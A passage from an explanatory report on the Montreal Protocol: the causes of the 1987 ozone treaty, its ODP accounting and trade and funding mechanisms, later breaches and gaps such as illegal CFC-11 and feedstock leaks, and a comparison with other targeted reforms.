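The treaty's negotiators disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Benedick maintained that it had little formal part in the talks. He told the Senate that most scientists still considered it an anomaly because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. But Reinstein called the hole's discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations."

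Many later writers agree with Reinstein. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that international efforts to regulate CFCs made little progress until 1985. In a 2026 blog post that draws on a study by the political scientists Albrecht and Parker, Jehn describes the ozone hole as a dramatic focusing event that created urgency. The hole meets part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since the public and policymakers learned of it at about the same time, but it had been growing for years and nobody lived under it.

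Documents from the time support Benedick's account of the evidence officials used. When the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated the benefits of a treaty in May 1987, it relied on models of gradual global depletion. Neither its memo nor its June talking points for the President mentioned Antarctica. The size of the cuts also supports his account. The panel's findings implied that merely stabilizing atmospheric chlorine would make the hole permanent, so negotiators trying to close it would have needed much more than a 50 percent cut. Negotiators moved to a full phaseout only after scientists had linked the hole to CFCs.

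The hole could still have influenced the treaty through public opinion, and through officials and executives who wondered what else the models had failed to predict. The US government and American industry both took stronger positions in the autumn of 1986, after the discovery. But governments had asked for a protocol to be completed by 1987 before they knew about the hole, so it could not have prompted the talks. It probably made a strong agreement easier to reach, though no record shows by how much.

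### Experts inside the government

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits the agreement to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values and policy goals as well as scientific beliefs. Its members gathered evidence, passed it to governments and companies, and helped them write their policies. In the mid-1980s, for example, about 150 scientists from several countries worked for more than a year on a joint, nearly 1,100-page assessment of the ozone layer. Governments that had been citing different studies could then base their arguments on the same assessment.

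The assessment was complete before the United States adopted its goals on November 28, 1986. White House papers filed with a memo by Hill (1987), *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone*, list these goals as an early freeze followed by cuts that could reach 95 percent. At the time, many uses had no commercial substitute ready, and the economic advisers had not yet done their calculations.

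The network may not have been separate from the government it is supposed to have persuaded. Haas's list of members, reproduced in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the officials who made the policy count as members, the community influenced policy almost by definition. Farman's membership also did not persuade the British government. According to Benedick, it stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had found the ozone hole, and American chemical manufacturers, who wanted the uncertainty resolved one way or the other, made up the shortfall.

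The American position also had a legal cause. In 1977 Congress had authorized the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, a standard that did not require proof. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for not acting, and a court ordered the EPA to propose a decision by December 1, 1987. American officials expected that without a treaty the United States might have to restrict CFCs alone, which would hurt its companies and do little for the ozone layer.

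### What DuPont wanted

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter, according to GESDA. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy whom GESDA interviewed, argues that the market leaders saw an advantage in regulation. They faced growing competition from producers in countries such as Mexico, India and China, and they were better placed than these rivals to develop substitutes. In his view, the treaty gave DuPont a new market it could dominate.

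In September 1986, three months before formal talks began, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls. At about the same time, DuPont announced that it supported a worldwide limit on emissions and could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The company had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s but shelved them because they would cost more than CFCs.

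European companies had less to gain. Reinstein recalled that Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries did not yet have substitutes, and he came to see the talks as partly a trade negotiation on behalf of rival firms. Benedick said European executives often served on their governments' delegations, and that his team once found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

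But DuPont did not act as if it wanted CFCs banned. In early March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on March 15, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The market for substitutes had not changed in those three weeks, so the scientific findings better explain the timing. The company may also have feared lawsuits or further regulation once the evidence was public.

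Commercial interest better explains why American industry did not fight the treaty. If the United States was going to restrict CFCs anyway, DuPont would want its European competitors to face the same limits. American companies had already lost most of the spray-can market at home, while Europeans had kept theirs. When members of Reagan's cabinet tried to weaken the US position in 1987, industry did not join them.

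### A benefit of 100 to 1

The cabinet dispute began in early 1987, when Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments questioned the science behind the US goals and their cost. White House aide Paul Gigot asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phasedown. This was a fair question in February 1987, when nobody had yet shown that CFCs were reducing ozone. The opponents did more harm to their case by suggesting, according to Benedick, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

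On May 15 Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, set out the estimates of the Council of Economic Advisers, of which he was a member:

| Step | US skin cancer deaths avoided | Benefit (1987 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20 percent cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion |
| Further 30 percent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion |

The EPA expected these deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. The council estimated that the freeze and the first cut would cost no more than $13 billion in total, which made the benefits about 100 times larger than the cost. It left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and crop damage, which would have raised the benefits further. But it assumed that people would not change their behaviour to avoid the sun and, according to its talking points, that there would be no breakthrough in treating cancer.

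Because the ratio was 100 to 1, these assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If the treaty saved only a tenth as many lives, the benefits would still be ten times the cost. The choice of how to value future lives could have made a larger difference. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, explains that the result depended partly on the ethical principle that people in later generations should count as much as people alive today. Most of the deaths were decades away, so an analyst who gave them much less weight would have found a much smaller benefit.

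The cabinet was mainly fighting over the further cut of 30 percent, about which the council was more cautious. The council gave no ratio of benefits to costs for this cut, saying only that it appeared justified and that the ratio was much smaller. Still, if the further cut had cost as much as the $13 billion limit for the first stage, its benefits would have been about eight times the cost.

The Council of Economic Advisers' support mattered because the council usually opposed regulation. In *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the council admitted it had been sceptical at first and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. It also warned that foreign producers would "get a free ride" if Congress or the courts forced the United States to act alone.

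Reagan met his cabinet on June 18 and wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. By June 24 he had approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, including the automatic second cut. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which published many of the documents, concludes that the cost-benefit analysis must have played a major role. But Reagan left no explanation, and Benedick gave more credit to Secretary of State George Shultz, who had intervened behind the scenes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the analysis convinced Reagan, but according to the Independent Institute, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputes this.

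The United States had adopted its goals almost six months before the economists wrote their memo, so their figures did not produce the policy, though they may have saved it. The figures also covered only American lives and costs, so they cannot explain why other governments signed. The European Community changed its position partly because West Germany, which had a large chemical industry, stopped defending CFCs.

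### Finding out whether industry could do without CFCs

Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on how governments obtained technical advice. Parson argues, according to a summary in *Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014), that authoritative scientific assessments broke the diplomatic deadlock. In his account, the treaty then brought industry experts into a process for judging substitutes and let governments change the rules quickly as knowledge improved.

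Only the scientific assessments came early enough to influence the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Governments agreed to set up the technical panel at a meeting in The Hague in October 1988, more than a year after the signing. Negotiators had to set targets without knowing how industry would meet them, and Benedick acknowledged that the targets were initially beyond the best available technology.

The panel matters more for what happened next. An official cannot easily tell whether a factory needs CFCs to clean its circuit boards, and the factory's owner has a reason to say it does. Engineers from companies that use the chemicals can test such claims against their own experience. Some had already begun looking for alternatives. In January 1988 several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington, and the telephone company AT&T announced a solvent made from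 citrus fruit that could replace one CFC in cleaning electronics.

Epstein and colleagues doubt that any one factor explains the treaty's success. They think several worked together, but caution against generalizing from one case. The order of events supports their view. Scientific advice and the threat of a court-ordered rule came before the American goals, industry's acceptance removed a powerful opponent, and Reagan's decision kept the second cut in the treaty. Proof that CFCs caused the hole and evidence that industry could replace them came later. By July 1989 UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) was comparing the controls agreed in Montreal with a complete phaseout.

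## How the Montreal Protocol cuts production, keeps countries in and corrects itself

The cuts that governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 were too small to close the ozone hole, and China and India refused to join. Today every country belongs to the treaty, and members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. They did this by repeatedly tightening the rules and giving countries outside the treaty more reasons to join.

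### Counting tonnes by the damage they do

The treaty's negotiators chose to limit the production of CFCs rather than their emissions because it is much easier to count what leaves a few companies' factories. CFCs harm the ozone layer only after they escape, but they leak from millions of refrigerators, air conditioners and sheets of insulating foam, and no government could have measured that. The negotiators capped consumption as well.

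A tonne of one chemical can destroy far more ozone than a tonne of another. The treaty gives each substance an ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is the ozone loss that a kilogram of it causes relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-12, a refrigerant, has an ODP of 1.0. CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, has an ODP of 0.8, and halon-1301, which puts out fires, has an ODP of 10. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by the ODP and adds up the results for the whole group:

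Weighted consumption = sum of ODP × (production + imports − exports)

Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 3,000 of them. It also makes 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 and imports another 1,000.

| | Made | Imported | Exported | Consumed | ODP | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 10,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 1.0 | 7,000 |
| CFC-113 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 0.8 | 4,800 |
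| Total | | | | | | 11,800 |

If these are the country's figures for the base year, a 50 percent cap allows it 5,900 weighted tonnes. It could halve its use of both chemicals. It could also keep all 6,000 tonnes of the solvent, CFC-113, which count as 4,800 weighted tonnes, and cut the refrigerant, CFC-12, to 1,100 tonnes. Or it could give up the solvent and keep 5,900 tonnes of the refrigerant. For every four tonnes of CFC-12 it gives up, it can keep five tonnes of CFC-113.

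The cap on production works the same way. This country's weighted production is 14,000 tonnes, so after a 50 percent cut it may make 7,000 tonnes, plus a small allowance for supplying developing countries.

This freedom made the treaty cheaper to comply with. In 1987 nobody knew which uses of CFCs would be hardest to replace, and with a group cap the negotiators did not have to guess. Companies could start with the easy uses and leave the hard ones until engineers found a substitute. But the freedom applies only within a group. Halons have a separate cap, so a country cannot make more of them by cutting its CFCs.

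Members may subtract any chemicals they destroy by an approved method from their production totals. Since 1990 they may also subtract feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory turns entirely into something else. The caps also do not cover the CFCs already inside old refrigerators and foam, which scientists call "banks". These gaps seemed harmless at the time, because a chemical that no longer exists cannot destroy ozone, and a bank can only shrink once production stops.

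### Why a country might stay out

A cap on members' production does little good if other countries make up the difference. Each country also has a reason to let the others act, because a country that keeps making CFCs collects all the profit and bears only a small part of the damage. Epstein and colleagues describe ozone protection as very nearly a pure public good, since nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's protection leaves no less for the rest.

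The negotiators therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them in 1990 and, after a change to the treaty, stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and concluded that this was impractical because customs officers can't tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with CFCs.

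A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the limits anyway. The restrictions depended on whether a country controlled its chemicals, which countries usually proved by signing the treaty.

The first countries to join also needed protection, because they could have been left paying for cuts while everyone else waited. The treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. It met these conditions in time to take effect on January 1, 1989.

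### Barrett's tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions changed each country's incentives. A country would otherwise have done best by staying out, whatever the others did, but the restrictions made joining the better choice once enough others had joined.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Ten identical countries each decide whether to join. Joining costs a country 10, and its cuts bring a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. If all ten join, each receives 20 and pays 10, so each is better off by 10. But a country deciding alone counts only the benefit of 2 to itself, so joining would leave it 8 worse off. It stays out, and so do the others.

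Now suppose that a country that stays out loses 20 times the members' share of its trade. If members account for half of its trade, it loses 10. The country gets the same benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so the table leaves them out.

| Members' share of trade | Result of joining | Result of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8 | 0 | Stay out |
| 20% | −8 | −4 | Stay out |
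| 40% | −8 | −8 | No difference |
| 67% | −8 | −13.3 | Join |
| 100% | −8 | −20 | Join |

A country benefits from joining once the members' share of trade passes 40 percent. If trade is spread evenly among the model's ten countries, each should join as soon as four others have. The model has two stable outcomes, one in which no country joins and one in which all of them do.

The entry threshold helps countries reach the better outcome. A government can ratify early at no risk because it has no obligations until enough others have ratified. If members hold two-thirds of trade when the treaty takes effect, they are well past the tipping point. The protocol's actual threshold was based on consumption of the chemicals rather than trade, but the same rich countries dominated both.

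Lowering the cost of joining also moves the tipping point. If other countries paid 6 of the 10 that joining costs, a country would lose only 2 by joining, and membership would become worthwhile once members accounted for just over 10 percent of its trade.

Trade threats often fail because carrying them out also hurts the country that makes them. Barrett thinks the protocol's threat was credible. Members had closed factories and raised their own costs, so cheap CFCs from outside would have undercut their companies and undone the environmental gain. They had reason to keep those imports out even if the ban persuaded nobody to join. Once every country has joined, the ban costs nobody anything.

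The model fits some countries better than others. For the United States, the benefit of 2 is much too low, since the government's economists expected the first cuts to be worth about 100 times what they cost. Barrett believes the United States would have gained from acting alone. In his account, the trade restrictions mattered for countries that expected less benefit from their own cuts, and for keeping production from moving to those countries. In the model, all countries also depend equally on trade, but a very large country can sell refrigerators to its own people and so loses less from a ban.

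### What brought in China and India

China and India were such countries. The 1987 treaty offered developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a ten-year delay in making cuts. CFCs were a minor import for most of them, but China and India had their own factories and hundreds of millions of people who did not yet own a refrigerator. Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, describes how the two governments jointly argued that the countries that had done most of the damage should pay for most of the repair. A former Indian official thought it grossly unfair to make poor countries "spend money to solve problems created by other countries".

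Members accepted much of this argument in London in 1990, when they created the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into the fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. China and India also bargained over the amount. The fund was to start with $160 million, and rich countries promised to raise this to $240 million if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

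Research that Tieszen cites calls the fund China's "dominant incentive". This is some evidence against Barrett's emphasis on trade, because the two countries rejected a treaty that already threatened a trade ban and accepted one that also offered money. But the ban on importing the chemicals began only in 1990, and the ban on products came later, so the two governments could have been responding to both the money and the trade threat. Tieszen adds that China wanted to keep exporting goods to members, which it could not have done if the goods contained CFCs. In the model, both explanations can hold, because money lowers the number of members needed for the trade threat to work.

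The fund gives developing countries a reason to comply after they join, because those that do not meet its procedural requirements can lose their funding. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs it, so neither side can see it as belonging to the other. By July 2009 China had received $851 million, a third of all the money. It accounted for about 59 percent of the tonnes that the fund's largest recipients had agreed to phase out, so cuts there were fairly cheap.

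Members have also preferred help to punishment when a country falls behind. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports but did not expel it, which would have left a large producer outside the treaty. Foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. The approach was slow and could be seen as rewarding failure, but Russia ended production in 2000.

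### Changing the rules without a new treaty

Under the 1987 limits, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising well into this century. But the negotiators expected to learn more and required members to review the controls at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. One panel now covers atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and a third the available technology and its cost.

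After a review, members can change the treaty in two ways. An adjustment speeds up or deepens the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers. It binds every member, including any that opposed it, about six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. An amendment adds new chemicals or new kinds of obligation, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments rarely let others tighten their obligations. They probably accept it here because an adjustment only changes the timetable for something they have already agreed to give up. The voting rule also protects them, since an adjustment made without consensus needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. In practice, members have worked by consensus.

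| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Full phaseout of CFCs and halons by 2000 in developed countries, and by 2010 in developing ones; two chlorine-based solvents added; Multilateral Fund created |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Developed countries' deadlines moved to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons; HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide added |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences required for imports and exports |
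| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on making HCFCs; one more bromine-based chemical added |
| Montreal, 2007 | Phaseout of HCFCs brought forward by about ten years |
| Kigali, 2016 | Hydrofluorocarbons added |

In five years, developed countries went from a plan to halve their CFCs by the end of the 1990s to a plan to eliminate them by 1996. They could move this fast because each meeting started from a new assessment of the science and of what industry could do, and because the first cuts had shown that substitutes were cheaper and easier to find than companies had predicted.

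Some corrections allowed exceptions to the phaseout. People with asthma used inhalers that relied on CFCs to push out the medicine, and no good alternative existed in 1996. Members let countries apply each year to exempt such essential uses, and the technology panel checked whether an alternative had become available. This was a sensible way to keep a difficult use from delaying the phaseout of the others.

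Members introduced licences in 1997 to curb smuggling, a problem the treaty itself had created. Developing countries could legally make CFCs for years after developed countries had stopped, while millions of Americans still owned cars and refrigerators that needed them. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes into the United States, often labelled as recycled material, which was legal to import. Licences let officials in the exporting and importing countries compare records, but this does not catch shipments that neither country knows about, and smuggling continues. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, members failed to agree on further measures against illegal trade and postponed the question until the next year.

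### A world without the treaty

The 99.5 percent phaseout figure is based on what governments report about controlled uses, so it does not by itself show that the ozone layer is better off. To assess that, scientists compare the real atmosphere with a hypothetical one without the Protocol.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated an atmosphere in which ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and almost all the ozone there disappeared within about five years. Summer levels of the radiation that burns skin more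 than doubled over the northern middle latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live.

This simulation overstates what the treaty achieved, because it is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing for eighty years as the damage grew. The United States was already under legal pressure to act in 1987, and DuPont gave up CFCs in 1988, before any international cut took effect. Without the treaty, countries would more likely have passed scattered bans late, and producers elsewhere would have undermined them. The simulation still shows that the damage would have accelerated and that a delay of a few decades could have been disastrous.

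Evidence from the real atmosphere took longer to collect. The size of the ozone hole varies widely from year to year with the weather, so a few years of improvement could be due to chance. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, used a method that climate scientists developed to detect human influence on temperature. They ran models to find the pattern of recovery, by month and altitude, that a fall in ozone-depleting substances should produce. They then looked for this "fingerprint" in satellite measurements since 2005 and compared the match with what natural variation could produce by chance. With data up to 2018, they could rule out natural variation as the cause of the recovery with 95 percent confidence. Greenhouse gases also affect ozone, but they would have left a different pattern.

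The last two years show why such a method is needed. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, measures the hole's severity by the mass of missing ozone. That mass peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 the hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). An unusually strong ring of winds around the pole had kept the air there cold and isolated.

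Neither year provides much evidence about the treaty. The 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

Recovery is slow because much of what people sprayed from cans in the 1970s is still in the air. Since peaking around 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place.

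These dates may slip. In November 2026, The Pulse of NH reported that researchers' estimate for the Antarctic was the 2070s. The next full UN assessment was due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

Even developing countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs by 2010, and governments reported that they had. The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen a little faster each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that it was falling only about half as fast after 2012 as before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Old refrigerators and foam could not easily explain a rise that large, so somebody had probably started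 making the chemical again.

The measurements came from remote places such as Hawaii, which are good for tracking the global total but poor for finding a source, so they pointed only to somewhere in eastern Asia. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted making insulating foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

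Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then located much of the source using stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Air from the Chinese mainland often passes over these islands, and the instruments recorded spikes of CFC-11 when it did. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air in each spike came from. They concluded that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

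China's government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some of the people involved. Two papers published in 2021 reported that global CFC-11 emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the average for 2008–2012, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The episode will delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly if little of the illegal CFC-11 remains in foam, but nobody knows how much remains.

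This was the largest known breach of the treaty, and it was corrected. Scientists identified the provinces about a year after the first paper, and emissions fell roughly a year later. But the treaty's reporting system had missed the problem for years, because it depends on governments to declare what their factories make. Scientists found the problem with instruments set up largely for research, and they were lucky that two stations stood downwind.

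Large parts of the world have no such monitoring stations. The source of the rest of the rise in CFC-11 remains unknown, and a factory in a region without monitoring might go unnoticed. Members discussed new stations in November 2026, particularly for the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for host countries, and the Ozone Secretariat reported no decision.

### Leaks that the treaty permits

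Feedstock is a larger problem than the negotiators expected, although the factories that use it aren't breaking any rules. Members exempted it because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*). Members also expected industry to need less feedstock over time.

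Both assumptions were wrong. The study found that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). These figures imply that emissions by weight are about 19 times what they would be at the 2000 level of use and the assumed leak rate. Factories turn the chemicals into newer refrigerants and into plastics such as Teflon, and demand for both has grown.

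At current rates, the leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), until about 2073. The UN's 2022 assessment gives 2040, but the two dates seem to measure different things. The 2073 date appears to be when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 level. Ozone itself should return sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there.

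A seven-year delay is small compared with the damage the treaty prevented. The leaks that cause it are also easier to stop than most other remaining emissions, because they come from a limited number of chemical plants and the treaty already has a procedure for revising its rules. Members could require the plants to limit and measure their leaks, or end the exemption for feedstocks that have a substitute. Emissions from old foam and refrigerators are much harder to stop, because someone would have to collect the foam and refrigerators.

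### Substitutes that warm the climate

Industry replaced CFCs partly with chemicals that caused other problems. The first substitutes were often hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain hydrogen and therefore mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. The most common one, HCFC-22, has an ozone depletion potential of only 0.055, but it still destroys some ozone, so members treated HCFCs as temporary. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine or bromine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

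Replacing CFCs with HFCs still helped the climate, because CFCs cause more warming. By the treaty's figures, a tonne of CFC-12 warms the climate as much as 10,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. The figure for HFC-134a, which replaced it in car air conditioners, is 1,430. But people were buying far more air conditioners. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and without controls emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050.

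After seven years of talks, members added HFCs to the treaty in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, although HFCs do not harm ozone. The legal justification was that the Vienna Convention also covers changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. The better reason was practical, since the same companies made the chemicals, the same officials licensed them, and the same fund could pay developing countries to change. Members also kept the method of counting, but they weight each tonne by its warming effect instead of its ODP.

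Developed countries began cutting HFCs in 2019 and must reach an 85 percent cut by 2036. Most developing countries started with a freeze in 2024 and must cut 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India and several hot countries, begins in 2028 and has until 2047 to cut 85 percent. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100, assuming HFCs would otherwise have kept growing.

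Kigali is an amendment, so it binds only the countries that ratify it. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that by mid-November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment and 22, including Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine, had not. In 2033, members that have ratified are to stop trading HFCs with those that have not. In Barrett's terms, ratification is far past any plausible tipping point, so the ban should affect the remaining countries if they need to import HFCs.

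Some emissions do not match what governments report. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22 and one of the strongest greenhouse gases that the treaty controls. China and India had reported that they were destroying almost all of theirs by 2017, yet Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) found that global emissions reached a record in 2018. Members had still not explained the gap at their meeting in November 2026. They asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements, but sharing is voluntary, so a country that is hiding emissions can decline.

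The same meeting set the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027–2029 at $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks.

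The new budget covers only 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need, just as most developing countries have to start making real cuts in HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat calls the budget adequate, and it may be right, since the fund's unspent money suggests that countries cannot always use their grants as quickly as the panel assumes. But the panel expects these countries to need a further $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030–2032, and any work they postpone for lack of money will add to that.

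## Which features of the incidents and institutions made targeted reform possible

The three responses were very different. Ozone depletion led to a treaty with 198 members and its own fund, the Tylenol tampering led to foil seals on bottles of painkillers, and air accident investigation is a permanent process that keeps producing new reforms. Any features they share may therefore help explain why they addressed root causes.

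Eight features seem worth comparing. In the table below, the first four describe the incident and the last four describe the institutions that responded to it. "No" means that a case succeeded without that feature.

| Feature | Tamper-evident packaging | Air accident investigation | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable causal chain | Mostly: investigators found where the poison went in, but not who did it | Usually, sometimes after years | No: in 1987 the role of CFCs was still a theory |
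| Cause shared by future cases | Yes: somebody opens a package unnoticed | Often, depending on the accident | Yes: chlorine and bromine reach the stratosphere |
| Affordable substitute or redesign | Yes: one or two cents a package | Sometimes: the fuel-tank rule took 12 years | Partly: ready for spray cans, but not for many other uses |
| Harm that can be counted | Partly: too few deaths to show a trend | Yes: deaths per boarding | Partly: tonnes produced, but no identifiable victims |
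| Authority or expertise beforehand | Yes: existing drug law | Yes: permanent investigators | Partly: scientists and national laws, but no world regulator |
| Diagnosis separate from blame and from the regulator | No: the police handled blame, but the FDA judged its own rule | Yes: in the US since 1975 | Partly: expert panels advise, governments decide |
| Few producers, able to gain from a common rule | Partly: many firms, but one trade group and a brand to rescue | Partly: few manufacturers, many airlines | Yes: a few companies made most CFCs |
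| Built-in revision | No: each amendment followed more deaths | Yes: every major accident starts a new inquiry | Yes: a review at least every four years |

A reform can apparently succeed without one of these features. But where one was missing in these cases, either something else took its place or the reform was worse for lacking it. Governments that acted on CFCs without proof had a specific chemical mechanism to go on. The packaging rule had no scheduled review and no outside body to criticize it, and five more people died before the FDA required a seal on every capsule.

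The other five features appear at least partly in all three cases. It is tempting to call them the recipe for a targeted reform.

### Why three successes cannot settle it

This report includes all three cases because the responses worked, so the cases cannot show which features were necessary. A feature that every successful response has may be just as common among failed ones.

Successful responses alone cannot show how often a response succeeds when an affordable remedy exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments responded to 100 crises and addressed the root cause in 10, all of which had an affordable remedy. If 80 of the 90 failures also had one, responses with an affordable remedy succeeded only 11 percent of the time. If only 5 of the failures had one, the rate was 67 percent. The 10 successes would look the same in both cases. They also don't rule out a success elsewhere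 that had no affordable remedy.

One success without a feature shows that the feature is not necessary for success, so each "No" is more informative than a row of "Yes".

There are also far more features than cases. Epstein and colleagues studied the Montreal Protocol with a database of about 200 variables, so they compared 1977–1988 with 1989–2012 to narrow down the possible causes of its success. Scientific consensus and technological substitutes were absent in the earlier period and present in the later one. This suggests that they contributed to the treaty's success, but they may also partly be results of it, because governments signed the treaty in 1987, within the earlier period. Leadership was present throughout, so it cannot explain the change by itself. Graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that grow with the offence, were absent throughout, though research on shared fisheries and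 forests associates them with success.

Their comparison also casts doubt on one of the eight features, the small number of producers. According to theories of collective action, a small group with similar interests organizes more easily than a large and divided one. In the 1980s the big CFC producers were few and had similar interests, while the governments were numerous and deeply divided. The theory therefore predicted that industry would block the treaty. A small number of producers is easier to reach but can also resist more easily, so this feature probably helps only when the producers can gain from the rule.

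Hindsight is another difficulty, because anyone filling in such a table knows how each case ended. The advisory groups that first rejected nitrogen systems for fuel tanks as too expensive would have written "No" beside "affordable redesign".

Similar cases where reform failed are a better test of the list, because they can show which of its features were present there too.

### Ozone and climate

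Climate change and ozone depletion are both caused by long-lived gases from many countries, and no country can stop either alone. Rich countries released most of the gases at first. Yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, achieved far less than the Montreal Protocol. The United States never ratified it, and many of the countries that did were missing their targets when Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, asked why the two treaties had turned out so differently.

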